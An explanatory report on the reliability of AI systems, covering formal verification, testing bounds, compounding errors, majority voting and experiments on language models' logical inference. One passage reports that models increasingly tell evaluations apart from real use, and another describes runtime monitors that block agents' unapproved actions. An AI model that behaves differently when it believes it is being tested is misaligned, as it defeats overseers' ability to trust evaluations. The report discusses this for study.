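# How reliable AI systems are in formal reasoning and high-stakes autonomous use, and the case for formal verification

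## What reliability and formal verification mean

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers have long applied it to small, critical pieces of software, such as the core of an operating system. Researchers now want to apply it to artificial intelligence, especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models are very capable but tend to fail where nobody expects it.

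In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the best AI systems were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. Yet in November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that its author had found with Claude passed a step-by-step computer check, as the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

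Models improved between February and November, which explains part of the gap, but most of it comes from whether a separate check catches errors. A search for a proof can fail ten thousand times and lose only computing time, because a separate program rejects the faulty attempts and only the one that passes matters. A weapon that picks its own targets has no such program to check its choices, so every choice matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, similarly concluded that in less extreme uses, current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

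### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and reliability is how dependably it does it. An average test score does not distinguish between the two. A reliable system performs consistently, handles small changes in the task, gives some warning before it fails, and causes limited harm when it does.

Suppose a company tests two programs that check supplier invoices, and each gets 90% of them right. The first handles every domestic invoice correctly and every foreign one wrongly, and a tenth of the invoices are foreign. The second has a one-in-ten chance of error on any invoice. The company can use the first program right away by sending foreign invoices to a clerk. If it uses the second, the clerk has to check every invoice, which is the work the company hoped to avoid.

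Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. The currency-blind program has p = 1 on domestic invoices and p = 0 on foreign ones, so it scores 1, the maximum. The erratic program has p = 0.9 on every invoice and scores 0.64. Because the score measures only consistency, a program that failed on every invoice would also score 1, so the score needs to be read alongside accuracy.

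The erratic program's one advantage is that a majority vote can correct some of its errors. If the errors are independent from run to run, voting over three runs cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, whereas the currency-blind program makes the same mistake all three times. Voting works for reading an invoice but not for paying one, because a second run cannot take back the money that the first run sent.

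Rabanser and colleagues took their four headings (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The American aviation regulator, for example, aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which an average success rate cannot express. For the same reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look fine on average. This matters most in high-stakes autonomous use, where a system's actions take effect without prior human approval and an error can be grave or irreversible. Their measures cover ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, so a good score doesn't show that an agent will be reliable when someone is trying to trick it.

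### How a language model answers and acts

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Developers use enormous amounts of text to adjust the connection strengths, called weights, between these units. Given some text, the network computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This random selection, called sampling, is the simplest reason why the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one another time. Operators can turn off sampling by always taking the most likely token, though tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic may still change the answer.

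Nothing in the way a language model generates text checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Logicians call a method of inference sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A language model may have learned to infer correctly almost always, but a method that sometimes fails is not sound. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes models as matching statistical patterns rather than making sound inferences. This pattern matching has already produced new theorems, but that does not make it sound.

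Developers have raised the rate of correct answers by training models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A setting usually called reasoning effort controls how much of this a model does. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max. A lower level shortens the model's thinking and reduces its tool use. Anthropic warns that its small model Haiku 5.5 is more likely to stop early or to skip a search or a check at low effort in long agent prompts. A model's test result therefore means rather little unless the testers report the effort level.

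An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request to look up a supplier. Model output used to be an answer for a person to read, but in an agent, ordinary software around the model (which developers call scaffolding) carries it out as a command. The software adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request.

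### Testing and proof: a sorting routine

A tester runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. A routine that sorts ten 32-bit numbers has about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible inputs, so the tester can check only a tiny fraction of them. Testing can typically show that bugs are present but not that they are absent, as Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues point out in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). A proof covers all possible inputs, but it requires a specification, which is a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must or must not do.

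A specification of sorting that requires only that the output be in order is incomplete. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. So does a program that overwrites the input with the numbers 1 to n, an example from the University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification*. The University of Maryland course notes *Sorting* include the missing requirement that the output contain exactly the items of the input.

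Even "exactly" needs care. If the clause asked only that the same values occur on both sides, a program could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 and pass. The Maryland notes count instead. For a sorting function f, the full specification then reads:

*for every list l: f(l) is in order, and for every value k, k occurs as often in f(l) as in l.*

People easily make mistakes here. The Lean course text *Specifications in Practice* states both clauses correctly in its code and gives a complete proof that one routine meets them. But the prose above the code wrongly states that a program returning the empty list would satisfy the same-items clause taken alone. The correct example is a program that returns its input unchanged. The computer still accepted the proof because it checks the code, not the commentary.

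The proof that insertion sort is correct has two short steps. Insertion sort sets the first item aside, sorts the rest, and puts the item back in front of the first element that is at least as large. First, an empty list comes out empty, which is correct. Second, suppose the routine is correct for lists of n items. Given n + 1 items, it then sorts n of them correctly, and inserting the remaining one at the right place keeps the list in order and adds exactly one copy of that item. So the routine is also correct for n + 1 items, and therefore for lists of every length, which is more inputs than any tester could run.

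A machine-checked proof is written so that a small program can check each of these steps. In Lean, the proof language most common in work with AI, that program is the kernel, and lecture notes from MIT describe everything else, including whatever a language model writes, as "untrusted search". If the kernel is correct, it doesn't matter how unreliable the proof's author is. But the kernel only checks whether a proof establishes the statement it is given. A user can write a complicated formula, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it without proving anything about prime numbers, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns. A similar problem occurs with programs. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of programs that language models had written and proved to meet their specifications. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and some of the programs were trivial as a result.

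A proof's trusted base is everything the proof takes for granted: the specification, the axioms, the checker, the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions, the hardware, and any description of the environment. Any of these can contain errors. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs that people found, with the help of AI, in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Lean's developers responded by encouraging many independent checkers and building checkers with their own correctness proofs.

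Engineers can shrink the trusted base, but removing one component usually means adding another. A Google DeepMind team proved its results about the compiled code of the encryption library in the messaging app Signal, not the source code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. This takes the compiler out of the trusted base. However, the team had to describe in Lean how the processor's instructions, the memory and the operating system's services behave, and the proof now depends on that description.

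### The main tools

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical or arithmetical constraints can all be true at once. To verify a step of the sorting routine, an engineer has the solver look for a counterexample, meaning numbers for which the list is in order before the insertion and out of order after it. If no such numbers exist, the step is correct. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, works this way, and the programmer mostly supplies hints. On hard questions, a solver may run out of time before finding an answer.

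Model checking exhaustively searches the states that a system can reach. The engineer describes the system as a set of states and moves between them, and a model checker such as SPIN or NuSMV looks for a path to a forbidden state. When it finds one, it prints the path, which makes the error easy to understand. The main difficulty is the number of states, since even thirty on-off switches have about a billion combinations.

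Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are programs that check proofs written by people or AI systems. They can handle statements far more complex than a solver can, including statements about infinitely many objects, but a person or AI system has to find the proof. This used to take years of expert labour, which language models have begun to reduce.

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events. For example, an agent that pays invoices might have the rule "never pay before approval", usually written (¬pay) W approve, which means that no payment happens until an approval does, and if no approval ever comes, no payment ever does. A run that goes "pay, approve" breaks the rule at its first step. But after a single approval, the formula permits any number of payments to anyone, so a careful author would tie each payment to its own approval. Even then, an agent that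 does nothing satisfies the rule, just as an empty list satisfies "in order". Dantas and colleagues therefore count a task as a safe success only if the agent both kept the rule and finished the task correctly.

### Where a proof can apply

When an AI system is involved, "verified" may describe any of four different things, and the invoice agent can illustrate all four.

If the agent writes a routine that adds up the month's invoices, engineers can require a proof that the routine meets its specification. This is called verified code generation, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's reliability. An erratic model will have more of its attempts rejected, but a program that passes is as trustworthy as its specification and the rest of its trusted base. The same applies to the Riemann proof, with a theorem in place of the program.

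A proof can also concern the neural network itself. An engineer might prove that the network reads the same total from every scanned invoice that differs from a given one by less than a set amount in each pixel. Checking the agent's code could not establish this, because the behaviour depends on the network's weights. The proof doesn't show whether the total is right, or what happens with scans that differ by more. Dantas and colleagues left this kind of work out of their survey except where it dealt with agents' plans, which suggests that the two fields have developed largely separately.

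Engineers can instead leave the model unchanged and constrain its actions. A runtime monitor is a program that checks each action against formal rules while the system runs and can block actions that break them. If the rules require approval for payments, the monitor will block any unapproved payment the model proposes, provided that every payment passes through the monitor and the record of approvals is accurate. The monitor cannot ensure that the agent pays the right supplier unless someone has managed to define "the right supplier" in a formal rule.

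The most ambitious thing to verify is the whole system in its surroundings. The claim might be that the company never pays for goods that did not arrive. To prove it, engineers need a world model, a mathematical description of the environment, which here covers warehouses, delivery notes, banks and perhaps dishonest suppliers. The proof then holds for the world as the model describes it. For sorting, the model hardly differs from reality, because a list of numbers is already a mathematical object. Warehouses and battlefields are not mathematical objects, so models of them can differ from reality, which is a large part of why success with theorems does not carry over to weapons.

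### Why the kinds of evidence may disagree

Evidence on reliability and formal verification comes from theorems on what testing and proof can achieve, controlled experiments that test a model on single inferences, repeated runs of agents on the same task, incident records, trials in which AI systems write proofs, and audits of verified software. Some of these measure capability and others reliability, so a favorable result from one and an unfavorable result from another can both be correct. Incident records document real damage but seldom show how many uses went well, so they rarely yield a failure rate.

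A success rate can change a lot depending on how successes are counted. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine language models from 2025 up to five attempts on most tasks, and returned the error messages after each failure. In Dafny, the best single model solved 67.5% of the tasks, while at least one of the nine solved 82.2%. The higher figure is useful to someone who has a checker and can try every model. Even the lower figure overstates how often an agent would succeed if it had only one attempt and that attempt took effect.

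Test results can also overstate reliability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do better in tests before release than in real use, partly because the tests are narrow and partly because the questions appeared in some models' training data. It adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The report itself is partly out of date. It drew on material published before December 2025 and listed mathematical problems that need novel insight among the things general-purpose AI could not do, which stopped being true within the year.

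Some of the evidence is also thin. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents and graded how much confidence each main finding deserves. Seven of the nine findings got the lowest grade, each resting on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

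## What mathematics says about testing, accumulated errors and proof

How much testing is enough depends on how rare the failures have to be. Suppose an agent processes n invoices, a random sample of those it will meet in use, and gets every one right. If it fails on each invoice with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out the values of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound:

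*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.*

If an agent processes 300 invoices in a row correctly, that shows it fails on at most about 1% of similar invoices. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester needs three million correct invoices in a row. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of invoices tested. The bound holds only for invoices like those in the test and for the version of the agent tested. Strictly speaking, the count starts again when the developer updates the model.

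### Testing for very rare failures

Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take three billion hours without a catastrophe. That is about 340,000 years for one machine running day and night, or about 340 years for a thousand machines.

Road deaths are more frequent than that, but still too rare for a test fleet to measure in a reasonable time. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

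Even this assumes perfect cars. If the cars kill people about as often as human drivers do, and the developer wants to know the rate to within 20%, the test takes much longer. The random error in a count of x deaths is about √x, so the developer needs to observe 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles by 2015. Commercial fleets have since driven many times that distance, but with passengers on board, so most of the evidence about deaths arrives after the release it was supposed to justify. Injuries are about seventy times as frequent as deaths, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough for them.

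In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot certify software on which lives depend. They considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A tester would have to run it for more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. Running ten thousand copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

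They also considered whether debugging data could reduce the testing needed. Programs tend to fail less often as programmers remove bugs, so one can fit a curve to the failure rate and extrapolate. In one set of data, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the curve continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

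Their calculation has an exception for systems that make few decisions, because a tester has to sample decisions rather than hours. If a system decides something once a month and a tester can simulate each decision in a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing, or roughly 14 million simulated decisions, would be enough to meet the same target. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight computers make ten or more decisions per second. The exception might better fit an AI system that rarely makes a grave decision, provided that the simulated decisions resemble the real ones and that something other than a person can grade 14 million answers.

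Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, but conceded that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. Butler and Finelli accepted testing for moderate reliability, but argued that anyone who needs one failure in a billion must either lower the target or stop expecting an experiment to establish it.

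### Small errors over many steps

An agent's task usually has many steps, so even a low error rate per step can make the whole task likely to fail. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task, then n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. To finish 90% of such tasks, the agent would have to average no more than one error in about 9,500 steps.

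Researchers often study this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested language models on this and eight other puzzles and found that accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. They had proposed that accuracy should decline gradually if the models were genuinely reasoning, and that an abrupt collapse would suggest pattern matching.

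For the Tower of Hanoi, that inference is doubtful. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, however long the puzzle, would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time and nine disks 0.6% of the time. On a graph this looks like a collapse, although the model is as accurate on the last move as on the first. Utsho and colleagues also report contradictory intermediate positions and poor transfer from one puzzle to another, which are better evidence for their view.

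### Ord's half-life model

In most real tasks nobody can say what counts as a step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by measuring a task by the time a human would need for it. His model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human work. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

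*S(t) = 2^(−t/h),*

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The longest task on which it succeeds with probability p is h × ln p / ln 0.5. If an agent completes half of all ten-hour tasks, it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 3.2 hours, and 99% on tasks of up to about 9 minutes. Each further nine divides the length by ten.

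Ord also applied the model to data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. At the time, METR had found that this length was doubling every seven months. At that pace, the model implies that agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%.

The evidence for a constant hazard was that it fitted METR's 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR had measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, and the difference was within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can make the whole task fail, and that agents were bad at recovering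 from mistakes.

Human success rates did not fit the constant-hazard model. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the twelve-hour ones. Ord writes that a constant hazard would give 6.25% at twelve hours, but twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the figure should be about 0.4% and the gap is much larger than he says. The gap could mean that people are better at correcting their mistakes, or only that METR pooled people of different ability.

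In February 2026 Ord changed his mind, as Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts, and wrote that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The new evidence included curves that Fergus Hamilton had fitted with one more adjustable number, the shape κ:

*S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).*

With κ = 1 this is Ord's model. With κ below 1 the hazard falls as tasks get longer, and Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. A falling hazard sounds like good news, and for very long tasks it is. For short ones the opposite holds, if the agent still succeeds on half of all ten-hour tasks:

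| Success required | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 1.2 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 31 seconds |

The estimates in the last row are extrapolated far from the 50% point, where METR's measurements are firmest, and they differ by a factor of 17. Anyone who needs 99% reliability should measure it directly.

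Zhao shows that we cannot tell from such curves whether an agent's hazard falls during a task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 20 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The overall success rate is then 73% at one hour and 38% at eight hours, whereas a constant hazard that gave 73% at one hour would give 8% at eight. The hazard seems to fall, although it is constant within every task, because the long tasks that succeed are nearly all easy ones.

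Running each task twice helps to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed at a four-hour task twice as at an eight-hour task once, because either way it has to work for eight hours without failing. In the example, both probabilities are 38%. If the hazard rises during a task, two successes are as likely as one success at a task less than twice as long. If the hazard falls, the equivalent task is more than twice as long.

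Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the first of two data releases, runs launched at separate times suggested a rising hazard for the five leading models. In the second, the same was true of three models out of five, but of none out of ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. It is still unknown whether the hazard rises or falls, because these results are mixed and the test assumes that a long task is like a short one continued. If long tasks are harder for agents in some way that human time doesn't capture, the hazard would appear to rise even if it didn't.

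### Making a reliable whole from unreliable parts

Engineers' standard reply to this arithmetic is that a reliable system doesn't need reliable parts. Memory chips and data links lose bits all the time, and error correction restores them. Its simplest form is a majority vote. If each of three independent answers is wrong with probability p, at least two are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is about 0.03% for p = 1%. Taking three votes on every step cuts an error rate of one in a thousand to about three in a million, and raises the success rate of the 1,000-step task from 37% to 99.7%.

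Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call covered one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were overly long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

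If the model is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

*pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).*

At an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly what the team measured for short answers, requiring a lead of three votes results in a wrong choice about once in a billion steps. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is then about 0.1%. Without voting, the chance of finishing without an error would be practically zero. MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. In theory, a lead of four votes would allow about a thousand times as many steps.

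The experiment shows that a language model can carry out a known procedure for a very long time, but not that it can find the procedure, because the prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program also solves the puzzle. They chose the puzzle because every step has one right answer that a computer can compare exactly, and MAKER could vote on each move before making it. It is less clear how to split a question such as whether a supplier is honest into small steps, each of which the model will probably get right.

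### Why shared errors break the arithmetic

Voting also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose that the model's chance of error, q, differs from one question to another. Two runs on the same question are then both wrong with probability

*average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q.*

If a model is wrong 1% of the time on average and every question is equally hard, two runs are both wrong once in 10,000 questions. If the model instead always fails on one question in a hundred and never on the others, two runs are both wrong once in 100, and voting doesn't help, as with the foreign invoices. If it always fails on, say, half a percent of questions and makes rare random errors on the rest, three votes lower the error rate from 1% to only about 0.5%. On a question where the model's most likely answer is wrong, more votes make the error more certain. The variation in difficulty that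 misled readers of the horizon curves therefore also limits voting.

MAKER's own results show some signs of this. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, the model never failed on the same step in two separate runs. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two, at most, expected if errors were independent. This happened when the team accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the number, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting, and the team could not identify why.

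The classic evidence comes from programs that people wrote. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by vote, a method called N-version programming. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the method's central assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

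Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests. On two of those tests, eight versions failed at once.

The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can fail in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees. The programs that shared faults came from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain the mistakes, and the same parts of the problem were probably hard for everyone.

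Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments by other researchers confirmed the result. Knight and Leveson concluded only that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that voting is useless.

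The question has become practical again because language models write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. Versions from a single model probably share more mistakes than programs written by 27 students. Using different models should help, though they are trained on much of the same text.

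Butler and Finelli showed why a company can't test whether its versions fail independently when the target is very strict. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. An engineer who took this as a sign of independence would calculate a system failure rate of three in 100 million hours, which is too low by a factor of more than 300.

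### What Rice's theorem rules out

Proof avoids the problem of sampling but has its own limit, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A property of a program's behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem is that for any such property, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

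Suppose someone had a procedure that decides whether any given program sorts every list correctly. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then sorts the list it was given by insertion sort. The new program sorts correctly exactly when P stops on x, because otherwise it never reaches the sorting. The procedure would therefore also decide whether P stops on x, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs and inputs. The same construction works for other properties.

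This means that nobody can build a checker that correctly reports "safe" or "unsafe" for every program. The theorem does allow a checker that sometimes answers "unknown", and people can still prove particular programs correct, as with insertion sort. Engineers therefore ask a program's author for a proof, because checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. The author can make the proof easier by writing the program with it in mind, for instance by using loops that clearly end. Lean by default accepts a recursive function only if it can establish that the function always stops. Engineers who require proofs will reject some correct programs because their authors could not find one.

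Rice's theorem does apply to an agent that writes and runs its own scripts. No filter can read an arbitrary script and always decide correctly whether it will ever delete the customer database. A runtime monitor can still block the deletion when the script attempts it, because the monitor only has to recognise the action, not predict it. The theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a neural network, which always ends after a fixed number of operations. Verifying a network is difficult because the number of possible inputs is enormous.

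Engineers still have to measure parts of a proof's trusted base, such as the speed sensor for a braking program, and the 3/n bound applies to these parts as it does to anything else they test. If they install three sensors and combine the readings by vote, they also need to know how often the sensors fail together. Butler and Finelli added that no experiment can show whether proof or voting works better at one failure in a billion, because neither kind of system would fail often enough to compare. Language models still fail far more often than that, so Meyerson and colleagues could check whether their model's errors were independent by counting the steps on which it had been wrong twice.

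## Controlled experiments on logical inference

As with the Tower of Hanoi, an ordinary program can compute the right answer to a logic problem, so researchers can count a model's errors exactly. The problems also contain every fact needed for the answer, so missing knowledge can't explain an error. In most recent experiments, a program called a generator produces fresh problems of growing size under a fixed rule, so a model can't simply have memorised the answers. The researchers then rewrite each problem without changing the answer and check whether the model still gets it right.

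### People in a line

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models on a simple rule: if A is in front of B and B is in front of C, then A is in front of C. Each generated problem describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people by comparing each person with the next, with the comparisons listed in shuffled order. The model must then answer a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends.

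Suppose four people stand in the order Ruth, Omar, Lena, Paul, with Ruth at the front. The original version might read: "Lena is in front of Paul. Ruth is in front of Omar. Omar is in front of Lena. Is Ruth in front of Paul?" Joining the second, third and first sentences gives the whole line, so the answer is yes. The reworded version reverses some sentences and shuffles them again: "Omar is behind Ruth. Omar is in front of Lena. Paul is behind Lena." The order of the people and the answer stay the same. But a reader who assumed that the first person named in a sentence is always further forward would get the original right and then put Omar ahead of Ruth in the reworded version.

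The models answered 200 such pairs at each of nine sizes, and Jiang and Zhai sorted the pairs by whether a model got both versions right, only one or neither. An average score doesn't show this split. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 averaged 73%, but it got both versions right in only 57% of pairs and only one right in another 33%.

Some of that is randomness. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-4.1 the same text twice, its two answers agreed 96.4% of the time, averaged over all sizes. Its answers to the two versions agreed 87.9% of the time, so the wording also had an effect. The other five models in the main comparison showed similar gaps, of 6 to 11 percentage points.

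Those six models answered with little or no prior reasoning. Jiang and Zhai also ran GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, and added a block of problems with 2,048 people:

| GPT-5.4's reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original / reworded | 2,048 people, original / reworded |
|---|---|---|
| none | 77.1% / 82.6% | 67.0% / 67.5% |
| low | 97.7% / 96.9% | 64.5% / 53.0% |
| medium | 99.4% / 98.8% | 85.0% / 61.5% |
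| high | 99.9% / 99.4% | 94.0% / 65.0% |

At high effort, GPT-5.4 makes almost no mistakes with up to 1,024 people. With 2,048, it still gets 94% of the original versions right but only 65% of the reworded ones, where guessing would get 50%. Its two answers agreed in 67% of the 200 pairs. Together, these percentages imply that it got both versions right in 126 pairs, both wrong in 8, only the original right in 62, and only the reworded version right in 4. If the errors had nothing to do with the version, the last two numbers would be about equal.

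Jiang and Zhai point out that at 2,048 people, the placement of the reworded sentences changes along with the line's length. For lines of up to 1,024 people, the generator reworded one continuous stretch at the back. For the largest lines, it chose between the two phrasings at random for each sentence, so they were mixed throughout. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, scattering the reworded sentences lowered accuracy on the smaller lines from 82.6% to 74.9%. Mixing therefore probably explains part of the drop at high effort too, but how much is unknown.

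The task also has a shortcut, because the question always concerns the two ends of the line, and each end appears in only one comparison. If a model finds "Omar is behind Ruth" and Ruth appears nowhere else, it can conclude that she is first without working out the rest of the order. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many inferences a model can chain together. GPT-5.4's errors in lines of 2,048 may be failures to find and read one sentence among 2,047.

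The test data may also contain a few errors. One of Jiang and Zhai's example prompts reverses a comparison, so its answer no longer follows. Such errors can't be common, since GPT-4.1 still got 84% right when Jiang and Zhai reworded every sentence.

An earlier version of Jiang and Zhai's generator had a more serious flaw. It listed the names in the order in which the people stood. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on such problems, and it scored at least 99% at every size up to 2,048. When they shuffled the list, it scored only 62% on the originals and 66% on the reworded versions, because it had learned to read the order from the list. The larger Qwen3.5-27B used the same clue without any training, scoring 90.5% with the ordered list and 77.3% with the shuffled one. The scores with the ordered list therefore overstated how well both models could reason about order.

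### How much the wording matters

Researchers noticed this sensitivity well before the current models. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school arithmetic problems into templates, changed the names and numbers, and found that models' scores varied from one version to the next. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the fruit was smaller than average, cut the score of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini by more than 65% and also lowered the score of OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview.

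A problem's format can lower a model's accuracy even without a story. In *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote the same logical formulas in mathematical notation and in the compact format that solvers read, which contains no distracting words. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 9 percentage points lower in the compact format. In the cases they examined, DeepSeek-R1 often tried to reason directly in that format, whereas GPT-4.1 sometimes translated the problem into ordinary notation first.

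Jiang and Zhai separated the effects of sentence order and phrasing. Shuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by at most 1.4 points, but rewording all of them as well lowered it by a further 9 to 11 points. When they replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left of" and "right of", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered yes to 78% of the questions although half the correct answers were no. The same change raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.4% to 86.2%, so which of the two models scored higher depended on the prepositions used.

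The experiments also used made-up words. Qwen3.5-27B handled "more zorbic than" about as well as real comparisons, probably because "more" and "less" already indicate the logical relation. With "vorpward of" and "morpward of", the open models gave consistent answers to the two versions hardly more often than chance, even though the prompt defined the two words as opposites.

Nearly all of these recent results come from models answering immediately. At medium or high effort, the wording barely affected GPT-5.4's answers on problems with up to 1,024 people. At low effort with 1,024 people, it gave the same answer to both versions only 78% of the time. Operators who lower the effort setting to save money may therefore make the model sensitive to wording again without noticing, because it would still answer short problems correctly.

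### Right answers for the wrong reasons

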